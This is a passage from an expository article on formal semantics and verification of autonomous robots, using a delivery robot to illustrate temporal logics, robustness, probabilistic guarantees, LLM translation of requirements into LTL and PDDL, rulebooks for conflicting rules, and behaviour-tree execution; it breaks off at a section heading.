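# Formal semantics for robot behaviour and the assurance of autonomous systems

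## What a formal semantics of robot behaviour is and what it can guarantee

A formal semantics of robot behaviour is a mathematical definition of what a robot program, plan or requirement means. It assigns to each expression in a language the set of behaviours that the expression allows. Checking whether a robot meets a requirement then means comparing sets of behaviours, which can be done by proof or exhaustive search. The approach belongs to formal methods, the branch of computer science that specifies and checks systems mathematically. Researchers have applied it to pilotless aircraft, road vehicles, surgical robots and farm machines, largely because a test covers only the situation in which it was run. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) argues that testing and simulation alone give too little evidence to certify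 an autonomous robot.

A formal language has a syntax, which determines which strings of symbols are well formed, and a semantics, which determines what the well-formed strings mean. A semantics can specify the steps that each construct causes, map each construct to a mathematical object, or state axioms from which the construct's properties follow. Robot engineers often save work by translating their language into another that already has a semantics. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (Ingrand, 2025) does this for behaviour trees, a popular notation for robot tasks. It translates each tree into a program in the formal language Fiacre, so that one set of tools can check the program before the robot moves and another can execute the same program on the robot.

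### One instruction, several behaviours

Suppose a dispatcher tells a delivery robot, "Deliver the parcel unless the battery is low." The instruction is grammatical but ambiguous, so the same run can be correct under one reading and faulty under another. For example, say "low" means below 20%, and the robot leaves with a 60% charge that drops to 19% halfway to the recipient. The robot must carry on if the condition applies only at departure, but if it applies throughout the trip, the robot must break off and drive to its charger with the parcel still aboard. The dispatcher may also have meant that a robot with a low battery should charge first and deliver afterwards, or that it is free to deliver or not.

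*CATWAY* (2026), a study of robot decisions that rest on language models, calls an instruction ambiguous if it has two or more admissible readings that lead to different actions. In *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026) work through the command "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". The words "while avoiding A" may attach to C alone or to the whole command, and each attachment gives a different formula in temporal logic, a notation for requirements over time. Under the first formula, a planner may accept a route to B that passes through A, which the second formula rules out. Their program keeps both formulas, with a plausibility score for each, so that the user can compare the resulting routes and choose. A formal semantics fixes what each formula means, but it cannot determine which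 one the person giving the command wanted.

Roboticists also use "semantic" to describe a map on which the robot's perception software has labelled regions and objects as "kitchen", "door" or "person". The labels on a semantic map are claims about the world and can be false, whereas a formal semantics is a definition, which can be unsuitable but not false in that way. Grounding connects the two by linking a symbol in a requirement, such as *person nearby*, to a detector's output. Linguists study the meaning of sentences as speakers use them. Fushimi and colleagues draw on that work to build a formula from the meanings of words, but the logic's definitions determine what the formula means, whatever the speaker had in mind.

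### The delivery robot and its software

The example throughout is a battery-powered robot that carries parcels through a building it shares with people. It must keep clear of them and return to its charger. It is currently driving at 2 m/s. It can accelerate at up to 1 m/s² and brake at 2 m/s², and its controller makes a new decision every 0.1 s. At 2 m/s it travels 0.2 m between decisions, and once the brakes engage it needs another second and another metre to stop.

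Robot software usually comes in layers, though names and borders vary from one project to the next.

| Layer | Work in the delivery robot | Typical mathematical description |
|---|---|---|
| Mission decisions | Choice of the next parcel, and of when to recharge | Transition system, sometimes with explicit beliefs and goals |
| Task execution | Sequence of steps in one delivery, and the reaction when a step fails | Behaviour tree or state machine |
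| Functional components | Localisation, detection of people, path planning | State machines that exchange messages; learned parts are harder to describe |
| Feedback control | Acceleration and steering, every 0.1 s | Hybrid system: discrete decisions plus continuous motion |
| Hardware | Motors, brakes, battery, sensors | Differential equations, or plain assumptions |

Each layer relies on the one beneath it to work. A mission plan can legitimately treat "drive to room 12" as a single step only if task execution, path planning and control can get the robot there. A theorem about the mission layer alone leaves this as an assumption. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves a small assumption of this kind. It shows that a controller can bring a robot to a stop at a waypoint on a straight lane, so that a planner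 above it can build a long path from straight segments.

### States, traces and satisfaction

A state records everything about the system that matters at one moment. For the delivery robot, that might be its location, its charge, whether it carries a parcel, and whether a person is nearby. A transition system consists of states and the steps between them. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition, which has six parts: a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a relation that contains the possible steps (*s*, *a*, *s′*), a set of initial states, a set of atomic propositions, and a labelling function that gives the propositions true in each state. An atomic proposition is an elementary statement such as *at the charger* or *battery low*.

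A trace is a sequence of states or events that records one possible run. A robot moves continuously and passes through infinitely many positions on its way down a corridor, so *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) records only the moments at which the set of true propositions changes. A trip of several minutes then becomes four entries: at the charger; under way with a parcel; under way with a parcel and a low battery; back at the charger.

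Most useful models are nondeterministic, meaning that several steps can follow from the same state. A person near the robot may walk on, stop or turn round, and the model includes all three possibilities without assigning them probabilities. Mitsch and colleagues also use nondeterminism to model the robot itself. Their model requires only that a position sensor's reading lie within a given error of the true position. The proof therefore covers a whole family of robots, and switching to a better sensor need not require a new proof.

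A specification is a requirement written in a language with a formal semantics, and for most purposes it can be treated as the set of traces it allows. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) define satisfaction as containment, meaning that a property holds for a program if every execution of the program belongs to the property. A single bad trace therefore violates the property, however improbable that trace is and however many good traces the program has.

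### Kinds of guarantee

Leslie Lamport introduced the terms safety and liveness in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), borrowing them from Petri net theory. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider made the distinction exact by treating a property as a set of infinite traces.

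- *P* is a safety property if every trace outside *P* has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Formally, if σ ∉ *P*, then for some *i* the first *i* states of σ, followed by any infinite sequence β whatever, still give a trace outside *P*.
- *P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning can still turn out well. Formally, for each finite sequence α there is an infinite sequence β such that αβ ∈ *P*.

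"The robot never touches a person while it is moving" is a safety property, because a violation occurs at an identifiable moment and nothing afterwards can undo it. "The robot eventually returns to its charger" is a liveness property. A robot standing in a corridor with a flat battery has not yet violated it, since someone may still carry it to the charger.

The operator more likely wants the robot to return *before* the battery is empty, which combines safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Here the safety part is that the battery never runs out before the robot gets back, and the liveness part is that the robot does get back. The two parts need different proofs. A safety proof uses an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. A liveness proof uses a measure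 of remaining distance or work that keeps shrinking but cannot do so for ever. A sensible robot needs both properties because, as Mitsch and colleagues point out, a controller can be perfectly safe by never moving, or live but unsafe by driving at full speed towards its goal and ignoring every obstacle.

"Liveness" in a robotics paper can mean something weaker than it does for Alpern and Schneider, who require a liveness property to hold on all executions. Under the waypoint theorem of Mitsch and colleagues, *at least one* run of the controller enters the goal region and no run overshoots it. The robot can therefore reach its goal if it makes the right choices, but it is not guaranteed to do so.

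They close that gap with a guarantee that includes a deadline. For a straight lane without obstacles, their theorem states that every run ends with the robot at rest in the goal region by the deadline, provided that the time allowed exceeds the total time needed to reach a chosen approach speed, drive to the goal region at that speed, brake, and complete one control cycle. Suppose the delivery robot starts from rest, 20 m from the near edge of its charging bay, with an approach speed of 1 m/s. The total is 1 + 20 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 21.6 s, and the bay must be longer than 0.35 m for the robot to stop inside it. A fixed deadline also makes this a safety property. No finite trace can violate "eventually at the charger", but a trace that passes the deadline with the robot still in the corridor violates the timed version.

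A probabilistic guarantee bounds the probability of a set of traces. For example, it might state that, with probability at least 0.99, the robot reaches its charger before the battery is empty. One failed trip does not refute such a guarantee. The model must include probabilities for events such as a blocked corridor or a lift out of service, and the guarantee depends on how accurate those figures are. In one case study collected by Luckcuck and colleagues, researchers modelled an existing scenario of a foraging robot swarm with probabilistic state machines and analysed it with PRISM, a probabilistic model checker.

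### The form that every result takes

Every result in this field states that a particular model satisfies a particular specification under particular assumptions. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes verification as a procedure that takes a model of the system *S*, a model of the environment *E* and a property Φ, and outputs yes or no. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system on which the property fails. Some tools accompany a "yes" with a proof that another program can check. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) starts from the traditional form *M* ⊨ *P*, "model *M* satisfies property *P*", and adds *E* to make the assumptions about the environment explicit.

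For the delivery robot, a complete statement might be as follows. The model is a robot that obeys the equations of motion, brakes at 2 m/s² and decides every 0.1 s. The specification is that it never touches a person while it is moving. The assumptions are that nobody in the building moves faster than a stated speed, that the sensors detect everyone within a stated range, and that the brakes work. If a child runs round a corner faster than the stated speed, the theorem is still true, but it no longer guarantees that the moving robot won't touch the child, because one of its assumptions has failed.

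Assumptions of this kind also appear outside formal proof. *CATWAY* describes its test scenes in prose, each with 18 named locations and ten numbered safety rules, and states that the description is complete and that the model should not infer extra objects or capabilities. Without that statement, nobody could say whether an instruction was infeasible, and real buildings come with no such statement. According to *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the main difference between robots and ordinary software is that the correctness of a traditional program is relative to a fixed and known model of the machine, whereas a robot's designer knows its surroundings only in part. Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge this limit on their own theorems, writing that collisions can never occur "as long as the robot fits to the model". Researchers disagree about how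 much such theorems establish about the physical world.

### How to obtain a result, and what it is for

Verification checks a system, or a model of it, against its specification. Validation checks that the specification and the model suit the purpose, for example that 20% is a sensible threshold for this battery on these routes, or that the brakes reach 2 m/s² on a wet floor. In certification, an authority or accredited body decides that a product meets stated rules. A robot can pass verification and fail validation, as when its engineers correctly prove that it checks the battery at departure, but the operator wanted the battery checked throughout the trip.

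The main techniques of verification are model checking and theorem proving. A model checker automatically explores all states of a model and either confirms that the specification holds or produces a trace that violates it. Engineers don't have to find a proof themselves, and they can use the counterexample to locate the fault. But the number of states grows quickly as the model includes more detail. A model that divides the delivery robot's floor into 1,600 cells, with ten battery levels and a parcel either aboard or not, has 32,000 states. Adding one person who can stand in any cell raises the number to 51 million, and adding a second raises it to 82 billion. Practical model checkers can avoid visiting each state individually, but the growth still limits what a model can include.

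Theorem proving derives the property by logical rules, and a program checks each step. Because the derivation can treat quantities as symbols, Mitsch and colleagues could use the prover KeYmaera to prove their theorems for any maximum speed, over continuous space, whereas a test would fix the maximum speed at, say, 2 m/s. The method takes human work, since someone usually has to supply the invariant that the proof depends on. In *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport (2025) recalls that he began to prove his algorithms correct in the 1970s because operations in parallel processes could occur in so many orders that he couldn't consider all the executions any other way. Robot software has the same problem because many of its components run in parallel.

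Another method, falsification, is a directed search for a run that violates the specification. Manganaris and colleagues class it with the weaker methods because, although it is good at finding bugs, a search that finds no violation guarantees nothing.

*Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest recent count of the methods researchers use. It covers the years 2007 to 2024 and includes only robots that move through their environment, on the ground, in water, in air or in space. A search of three databases returned 20,764 results. Keyword filters cut these to 428, and successive rounds of reading left 181 papers.

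| Method | Papers (of 181) |
|---|---|
| Model checking | 130 |
| Runtime verification (checks while the robot runs) | 24 |
| Theorem proving | 18 |
| Formal synthesis of plans from a specification | 17 |
| Formal synthesis of controllers from a specification | 15 |
| Formal specification alone | 6 |
| Combinations of several methods | 31 |

The rows overlap, so they add up to more than 181. Model checking's lead is too large to be an accident, but the lower ranks are less reliable. Azaiez and colleagues named model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving in their search terms, and they warn that this may have favoured those three. They also left out Scopus and Springer Link, which did not support the searches they needed. Papers published there could be included only through Google Scholar, where their export tool stopped at 999 results.

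Learned components, such as neural networks, appear in 31 of the 181 papers (a separate count from the 31 combinations). The yearly number has risen since 2018 but remained small, with at most six papers in 2024. These papers use much the same methods as the rest, except that controller synthesis is more common.

The papers' choice of formalism is even more concentrated than their choice of method. To describe the system, 117 papers used some form of state-transition model, while 12 used differential equations, the next most common choice. To describe the required properties, 90 used temporal logic and a further 21 used its probabilistic variants. Sixty-five papers paired a state-transition model with properties in temporal logic, and 58 of those then used a model checker.

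## Stating requirements in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, so a formula can describe how a situation develops. In 1977, Amir Pnueli proposed using it to reason about programs. Many later versions build on linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas describe one trace at a time.

An LTL formula consists of atomic propositions, the connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→), and temporal operators. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition. A trace is an infinite sequence *A*₀, *A*₁, *A*₂, …, where *A*ᵢ is the set of propositions that are true at step *i*.

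| Formula | Reading | Condition for it to hold at step *i* |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | *p* is true now | *p* belongs to *A*ᵢ |
| X φ | next φ | φ holds at step *i* + 1 |
| F φ | eventually φ | φ holds at some step *j* ≥ *i* |
| G φ | always φ | φ holds at every step *j* ≥ *i* |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ holds at some step *j* ≥ *i*, and φ holds at every step from *i* up to *j* − 1 |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0, and a robot satisfies it if all the robot's traces do. Three requirements for the delivery robot are:

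- G ¬(*moving* ∧ *contact*): the robot never touches a person while it is moving.
- G(*low* → F *charging*): whenever the battery is low, the robot is charging then or at some later step.
- *locked* U *at recipient*: the parcel compartment stays locked until the robot reaches the recipient.

Temporal operators have stricter meanings than the English words. "Until" in LTL requires the second event to happen, so a robot that finds the recipient gone and brings the parcel back, still locked, violates the third requirement. If the robot's operator accepts that outcome, the formula should be (*locked* U *at recipient*) ∨ G *locked*. The meaning of "next" depends on how the engineer records the trace. If the trace gains an entry only when some proposition changes, X *charging* refers to the next change, which may be minutes away. If it gains one every control cycle, X *charging* refers to the state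 0.1 s later.

LTL is defined over infinite traces, but real runs end. An engineer can treat the final state as repeating forever or use a finite-trace version of the logic. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) uses a finite-trace version to check the plans of agents built on language models. In this version, "eventually" means by the end of the trace, so a finished plan that never includes charging violates F *charging*.

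### A misplaced bracket

Compare the second requirement with a near copy:

- G(*low* → F *charging*)
- (G *low*) → F *charging*

Suppose the robot leaves with a 60% charge, its battery becomes low at step 2, and it is stranded in a corridor from step 3 onwards. The first formula is false on this trace, because the battery is low at step 2 and no charging follows. The second formula's condition is that the battery is low at *every* step. This condition is false because the battery is not low at step 0. An implication with a false condition is true, so the stranded robot satisfies the second formula. So does every other robot whose battery is not low at step 0, whatever it does afterwards.

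This is a case of vacuous satisfaction. A specification holds vacuously if you could replace some part of it with anything and it would still hold. Here you could replace F *charging* with "the robot eventually flies" without changing the result.

A correctly bracketed formula can hold vacuously too. Suppose the modeller forgot to let the battery drain. Then *low* is never true in the model, so G(*low* → F *charging*) holds, and it would hold even for a robot with no charging routine. Engineers can guard against this by also checking G ¬*low*. If it holds, the earlier result was vacuous. If it fails, the counterexample is a run in which the battery becomes low, so the requirement applies in at least one run.

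### Distances and margins

In LTL, *person nearby* is either true or false, but a robot measures distances in metres. Signal temporal logic (STL), into which Fushimi and colleagues translated their ambiguous command, replaces such propositions with inequalities over measured quantities and adds time bounds to the operators. If *d* is the distance to the nearest person, G[0,3] (*d* ≥ 0.5) requires the robot to stay at least 0.5 m from people for the next three seconds.

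Because the quantities are numbers, one can also ask by how much a run meets the requirement. Fainekos and Pappas defined a robustness value of this kind for temporal logic over continuous signals, and Donzé and Maler developed it for STL. The value ρ follows the structure of the formula:

- for *d* ≥ 0.5 at time *t*, ρ = *d*(*t*) − 0.5;
- for ¬φ, ρ is the negative of the value for φ;
- for φ ∧ ψ, ρ is the smaller of the two values, and for φ ∨ ψ the larger;
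- for G[*a*,*b*] φ, ρ is the smallest value of φ in the interval, and for F[*a*,*b*] φ the largest.

A positive value means that the run satisfies the formula, a negative value means that it violates it, and zero is inconclusive. Suppose the robot measures distances of 1.2, 0.9, 0.7 and 1.1 m at one-second intervals. The margins over 0.5 m are 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6 m. The robustness of an "always" formula is the smallest margin, here 0.2 m, so any measurement error below 0.2 m would leave the verdict unchanged. Falsification tools use the value to guide their search towards runs with smaller margins, and a runtime monitor can compute it while the robot drives.

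The figure of 0.2 m applies only to the four moments when the distance was measured. If the distance can change by up to 1 m/s, it could have fallen from 0.9 m to 0.3 m between the second and third readings and risen again to 0.7 m, and the robot would have broken the rule without any reading showing it. Robustness also depends on the units when a formula combines different quantities. Suppose the requirement adds that the charge must stay above 20% and the lowest charge is 25%. With distance in metres, the robustness is the smaller of 0.2 and 5, which is 0.2. With distance in centimetres, it is the smaller of 20 and 5, which is 5. The sign is the same in both cases, but the size means little until someone decides how many centimetres of distance should count the same as one percentage point of charge.

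### Probabilities

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) has a formula for the guarantee that, with probability at least 0.99, the robot reaches its charger before its battery is empty:

P≥0.99 [ ¬*empty* U *at charger* ]

The formula holds in a state if the traces that start there and satisfy the part in brackets have a total probability of at least 0.99. Suppose a corridor is blocked on one attempt in ten and the battery lasts for two attempts. If the attempts are independent, the robot fails with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which just meets the bound. If the corridor is blocked on one attempt in five, the probability of success is 0.96 and the formula is false. The independence assumption matters as much as the rate, since a pallet that blocks the first attempt will probably still be there for the second.

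### Patterns and structured English

Few engineers write such formulas from scratch. Many requirements take one of a few common forms, and a specification pattern gives the formula for one of these forms, with the propositions left blank. Mission specification patterns provide such formulas for mobile robot tasks.

| Pattern | Formula | Use in the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | G ¬*p* | Never enter the laboratory |
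| Visit | F *p* | Reach room 12 |
| Sequenced visit | F(*p* ∧ F *q*) | Reach the post room, then room 12 |
| Patrol | G F *p* ∧ G F *q* | Keep returning to both collection points |
| Response | G(*p* → F *q*) | Charge whenever the battery is low |
| Precedence | ¬*q* U *p* | Do not enter the lift before its door is open |

Even when using a pattern, an engineer must check what it allows. The sequenced visit lets the robot pass through room 12 on its way to the post room, as long as it returns to room 12 afterwards. To forbid the early visit, the engineer must add the precedence formula, which turns the pattern into the ordered visit.

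NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets users write requirements in restricted English instead of formulas. Its language, FRETish, has fixed places for the condition, component, timing and response. The recharging rule might become "when battery_low the robot shall within 10 minutes satisfy at_charger". *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) describes how FRET translates each sentence into metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to the LTL operators. FRET produces one formula about the past and one about the future. Other tools use the past-time formulas to check realizability, meaning whether any system could meet the requirements whatever its surroundings did. The model checker NuSMV uses the future-time formulas. Similar templates can also supply the requirements of an assurance case.

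Structured English makes translation into temporal logic reliable by shifting the work to the engineer who writes the requirements. Newcomb and Ochoa point out that the engineer must learn the template and its boundary cases, whereas most industrial requirements are written in ordinary prose. This is the main reason for interest in using language models to translate requirements.

### Translation by language models

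*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early measurement of how well models translate English descriptions of planning tasks into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL task has a domain file, which lists the possible actions with their preconditions and effects, and a problem file, which lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. The models received the domain file and had to write the problem file for tasks such as stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms or painting tiles. Of the problem files written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, 96.1% were parseable and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were semantically correct.

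Zuo and colleagues could measure correctness because they had a reference file for each task. Their program turns the reference and the model's file into graphs of objects and facts, adds every fact that the goal implies, and looks for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the graphs identical. Two files that express the same goal differently therefore count as equal. Part of GPT-4o's poor score came from unneeded type declarations rather than misunderstanding. Models often declared types for the objects although two of the three domains had no types, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored those declarations.

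The gap between 94.4% and 24.8% arises because the programs that process the goal do not receive the original request, so they cannot compare the two. Suppose a dispatcher asks for one parcel to go to room 12 and another to room 14, and the model writes a goal that mentions only the first. A parser accepts the file because its syntax is correct, a planner finds a plan, and a plan validator confirms that the plan achieves the stated goal, but the second parcel stays where it is. Parsing also cannot show which bracketing of the recharging rule is intended, since both are grammatical LTL.

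Training a model to write better syntax does not necessarily help it capture the right meaning. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, a 2026 comparison of LTL translators, GPT-4o produced well-formed formulas 67.4% of the time without examples in its prompt and 78.2% with five. The share with the right meaning rose only from 8.3% to 14.7%, largely because the model used proposition names that were not in the supplied context. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports a different fault. GPT-4o translated 49 of 112 aerospace requirements correctly, and one of its incorrect formulas required an output at the moment the system entered a mode. The equivalent for the delivery robot would be G(*low* → *charging*), which requires the robot to be on its charger as soon as its battery runs low, even if it is in the middle of a corridor.

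These results come from an earlier generation of models. Dantas and colleagues still cite Planetarium's figures, from 24.8% for GPT-4o to 34.2% for a specially trained open model, as evidence that specification is the bottleneck for today's agents. But *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports first-attempt scores above 90% for newer models on about 60 Planetarium problems. Temporal logic has proved harder. Newcomb and Ochoa had six models each write five formulas for each of 15 requirements from real software documents, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. Bayat and colleagues generated 897 distinct formulas at random, added rewritten versions of many, translated them into English by fixed rules, and had three models paraphrase the sentences. They also reworded some as navigation commands for a robot.

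| Source | Task | Model | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa and colleagues | Planetarium problems | Claude Opus 4.7 | 97% |
| Rosa and colleagues | Planetarium problems | GPT-5.5 | 93% |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | Requirements from software documents | GPT 5.2 | 83% |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | Requirements from software documents | Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% |
| Bayat and colleagues | Random LTL formulas, no examples | Claude Opus 4.7 | 68% |
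| Bayat and colleagues | Random LTL formulas, no examples | GPT-5.5 | 63% |
| Bayat and colleagues | Robot navigation commands | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% |

Rosa and colleagues' result is not directly comparable with the 24.8%, because they used their own prompts and a small sample, and because the Planetarium data were public before the newer models appeared. They also found that a cheaper model, gpt-4.1-mini, behaved much as GPT-4o had. After rounds of repair, all its files were parseable but only 27% were correct. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) reports more than 92% for all six models it tested, though in a narrow setting, with goals written by video-game testers.

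Bayat and colleagues' formulas are often far more complex than a dispatcher would need, with up to 80 symbols and nine nested temporal operators, and accuracy fell as complexity increased. Complexity can't be the whole explanation for the errors, because the best score without examples on an older, simpler benchmark was still only 74%. Faulty wording in the English paraphrases also caused some errors. Bayat and colleagues inspected the paraphrases that no model had translated correctly and rewrote 29.3% of all paraphrases, which raised the average score by about ten percentage points.

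Newcomb and Ochoa's hardest requirement permits manual override of a system except under two named conditions. Although the requirement is short, only 17% of attempts across the six models were right. A typical answer had the plausible but wrong form G((*a* ∧ ¬*e* ∧ ¬*h*) → X *override permitted*), where *e* and *h* are the exceptions. When either exception applies, the condition of the implication is false, so the formula is true whether or not the system permits override. The formula therefore does not prohibit override in those cases.

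The measured rate also depends on what counts as correct. *TLA+-Bench* (2026) tests translation into TLA+, Lamport's specification language, by running the outputs through a model checker. The same outputs score from 1.7% to 18.7%, depending on which defensible criterion the examiner applies.

An operator who needs a new formula has no reference to compare it with, and asking another model to judge it is a weak substitute. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of their language-model critic's verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. The critic had accepted three of the seven unfaithful translations. Bayat and colleagues use fixed rules to turn the formula back into English and ask the user to confirm it, while Newcomb and Ochoa recommend a tool that draws the formula as a timeline. If a translator offers two candidates, a program can look for a trace that satisfies one and violates the other. For the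 two recharging formulas, the trace shows the robot stranded in the corridor, and the dispatcher can reject it without knowing any logic.

Better provers do not remove the need for such checks. A verifier given the wrong formula can still report no errors, a danger Dantas and colleagues call false assurance. *MAGS* (Wu, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in a system that writes formal descriptions of software libraries and proves programs safe against them, tested with the recent models GPT 5.6 Sol and Opus 5. All 100 short command-line programs passed verification, but only 82 passed independent security tests. Most of the failures involved privileged access or concurrency, which the formal descriptions covered incompletely. All 20 robot-arm programs passed both checks, because their specification included the collisions and boundaries that the simulator measured.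 People also write faulty success conditions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failed episodes from OpenRUA, a system in which a model writes robot programs. In about a quarter of those episodes, the success condition was absent from the instruction or contradicted it.

### Requirements that cannot all be met

Requirements can conflict in practice even when each formula expresses exactly what the operator wants. Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from people and must eventually charge when its battery is low. Some traces satisfy both formulas, so they are logically consistent. But if somebody stands beside the charger and does not leave, the robot has to violate one of them. A realizability check can find this conflict during design, but it does not determine what the robot should do when the conflict occurs. If the specification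 is a plain conjunction of requirements, every remaining option is equally a failure.

Rulebooks rank such failures. A rule is a function *r* that measures how badly an outcome *x* violates a goal, with *r*(*x*) = 0 if there is no violation. For the distance rule, the violation can be the shortfall in metres, which is the absolute value of the robustness when the robustness is negative. A rulebook is a set of rules with an ordering by importance. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) explains that one rule may outrank another, as avoiding collisions outranks using turn signals correctly. Two rules may also be equally important, or the designer may leave them incomparable.

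The ordering of rules determines an ordering of outcomes. Outcome *x* is at least as good as *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, *x* violates some higher-ranking rule less than *y* does. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (2026) describes this as compensation, where an improvement on a more important rule must make up for any extra violation of a less important one. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) proves that this relation is transitive, so a rulebook cannot rank three outcomes in a circle. If the rules form a single ranked list, outcomes are ordered like words in a dictionary, and a lower rule matters only when outcomes tie on all higher rules.

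Suppose the delivery robot's list, from highest priority to lowest, is avoiding contact with people (measured by impact speed), keeping a clearance of 0.5 m, and avoiding damage to property. The robot is driving at 2 m/s when a person steps out 1.65 m ahead. In the worst case it needs 1.2 m to stop, which leaves 0.45 m between them. If it swerved instead, it would stay 0.6 m from the person but scrape a wall.

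| Option | Contact | Clearance shortfall | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0 m/s | 0.05 m | €0 |
| Swerve | 0 m/s | 0 m | €200 |

Swerving and braking tie on the only rule ranked above clearance. Swerving does better on clearance, so it ranks higher under the rulebook even though it does worse on damage, a lower-ranked rule. A weighted cost can give the opposite answer. If each metre of shortfall counts as €1,000, braking costs €50 and swerving €200, so the robot brakes. With weights, a large enough saving on property can always outweigh a small intrusion on somebody's space. Under strict priority no saving can, so the robot would scrape the wall even to avoid a shortfall of one millimetre. Strict priority suits contact with people better than it suits the last few centimetres of clearance.

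Raising the weight makes the two methods agree in more cases. Above €4,000 per metre, minimising the weighted cost also selects the swerve. For a shortfall of 0.01 m, however, the weight would have to exceed €20,000 per metre, and no fixed weight is high enough for every shortfall. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) therefore uses a family of weights in which the lower rules' weights become negligible relative to those of the higher rules. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) instead treats weighted costs as the case where all rules have equal rank. A rulebook never adds violations together when comparing outcomes, so a designer who wants a weighted sum within one has to merge the equally ranked rules into a single rule first.

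Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and Frazzoli (2026) develop the approach for robot control in *Formal Specification and Control Synthesis of Autonomous Robots Using Rulebooks*. In *Iowa State Researchers Develop Priority-Ranking Framework To Guide Robot Rule Conflicts*, a news report on the paper, Oxford (2026) contrasts the approach with dividing goals into hard and soft constraints. When every option breaks a hard constraint, a planner that divides goals this way can only report that the problem has no solution. If the person steps out 0.8 m ahead of the delivery robot and the robot has no room to swerve, it cannot avoid contact. Braking reduces the impact speed from 2 m/s to about 1.3 m/s, and a rulebook ranks that outcome higher because it measures how severely each option breaks a rule.

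Incomparable rules can leave the robot without an answer. If the designer does not rank clearance against property damage, neither braking nor swerving is better in the first example, and the robot needs a way to choose that is not in the rulebook. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) avoids incomparable rules by sorting all rules into priority classes, so that any two rules either have equal priority or one outranks the other. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues allow incomparable rules. Oxford reports that their framework also lets regulators fix the basic priorities and manufacturers add further goals beneath them. If the regulator's rules cover harm to people and property but not clearance, a manufacturer that adds the clearance rule must rank it below property damage, and the robot in the first example would brake.

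## Behaviour trees and the rules by which they execute

A temporal logic formula defines which runs are acceptable, while the delivery robot's task execution layer selects its next action. Engineers often write this layer as a behaviour tree. Game developers invented behaviour trees to control characters, and roboticists adopted them partly because a branch written for one task can be reused in another.

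Behaviour tree notation spread without a formal semantics. In *Execution Semantics of Behavior Trees in Robotics Applications*, Ghiorzi, Henkel and colleagues (2025) point out that subtle differences between software libraries, or even between two versions of one library, can make the same tree behave differently. A proof about a tree is therefore of little use until someone states which execution rules it assumes.

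### Ticks and return values

A behaviour tree runs in ticks. A tick is a signal that reaches the root at regular intervals, for example every 0.1 s, and passes from each node to some or all of its children. A node that receives the tick returns one of three values to its parent: *success*, *failure*, or *running*, which means it needs more time.

The leaves of the tree are conditions and actions. A condition, such as *BatteryOK*, returns success or failure at once. An action, such as *Deliver*, commands the robot and may return any of the three values. Driving to room 12 takes many ticks, so the action does its work in a separate thread and returns running on each tick until it finishes. This keeps each tick short and lets the tree react to other events in the meantime.

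The inner nodes determine which leaves receive the tick.

| Node | What it does on a tick | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Ticks its children from left to right until one returns failure or running | That child's value, or success if all succeed |
| Fallback (or selector) | Ticks its children from left to right until one returns success or running | That child's value, or failure if all fail |
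| Parallel | Ticks all its children | Success if at least *k* of the *n* children succeed, failure if more than *n* − *k* fail, otherwise running |
| Decorator | Ticks its only child, sometimes repeatedly | A modified result; an inverter, for instance, swaps success and failure |

Ghiorzi and colleagues define their nodes in Java code and explain them in prose, but the two differ on the parallel node. In the prose, the node fails if at least *n* − *k* children fail. In the code, which is correct, it fails only if more than *n* − *k* do. When all children must succeed, *n* − *k* is zero, so a programmer who followed the prose would build a node that can fail before any of its children has.

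### Two meanings of "Sequence"

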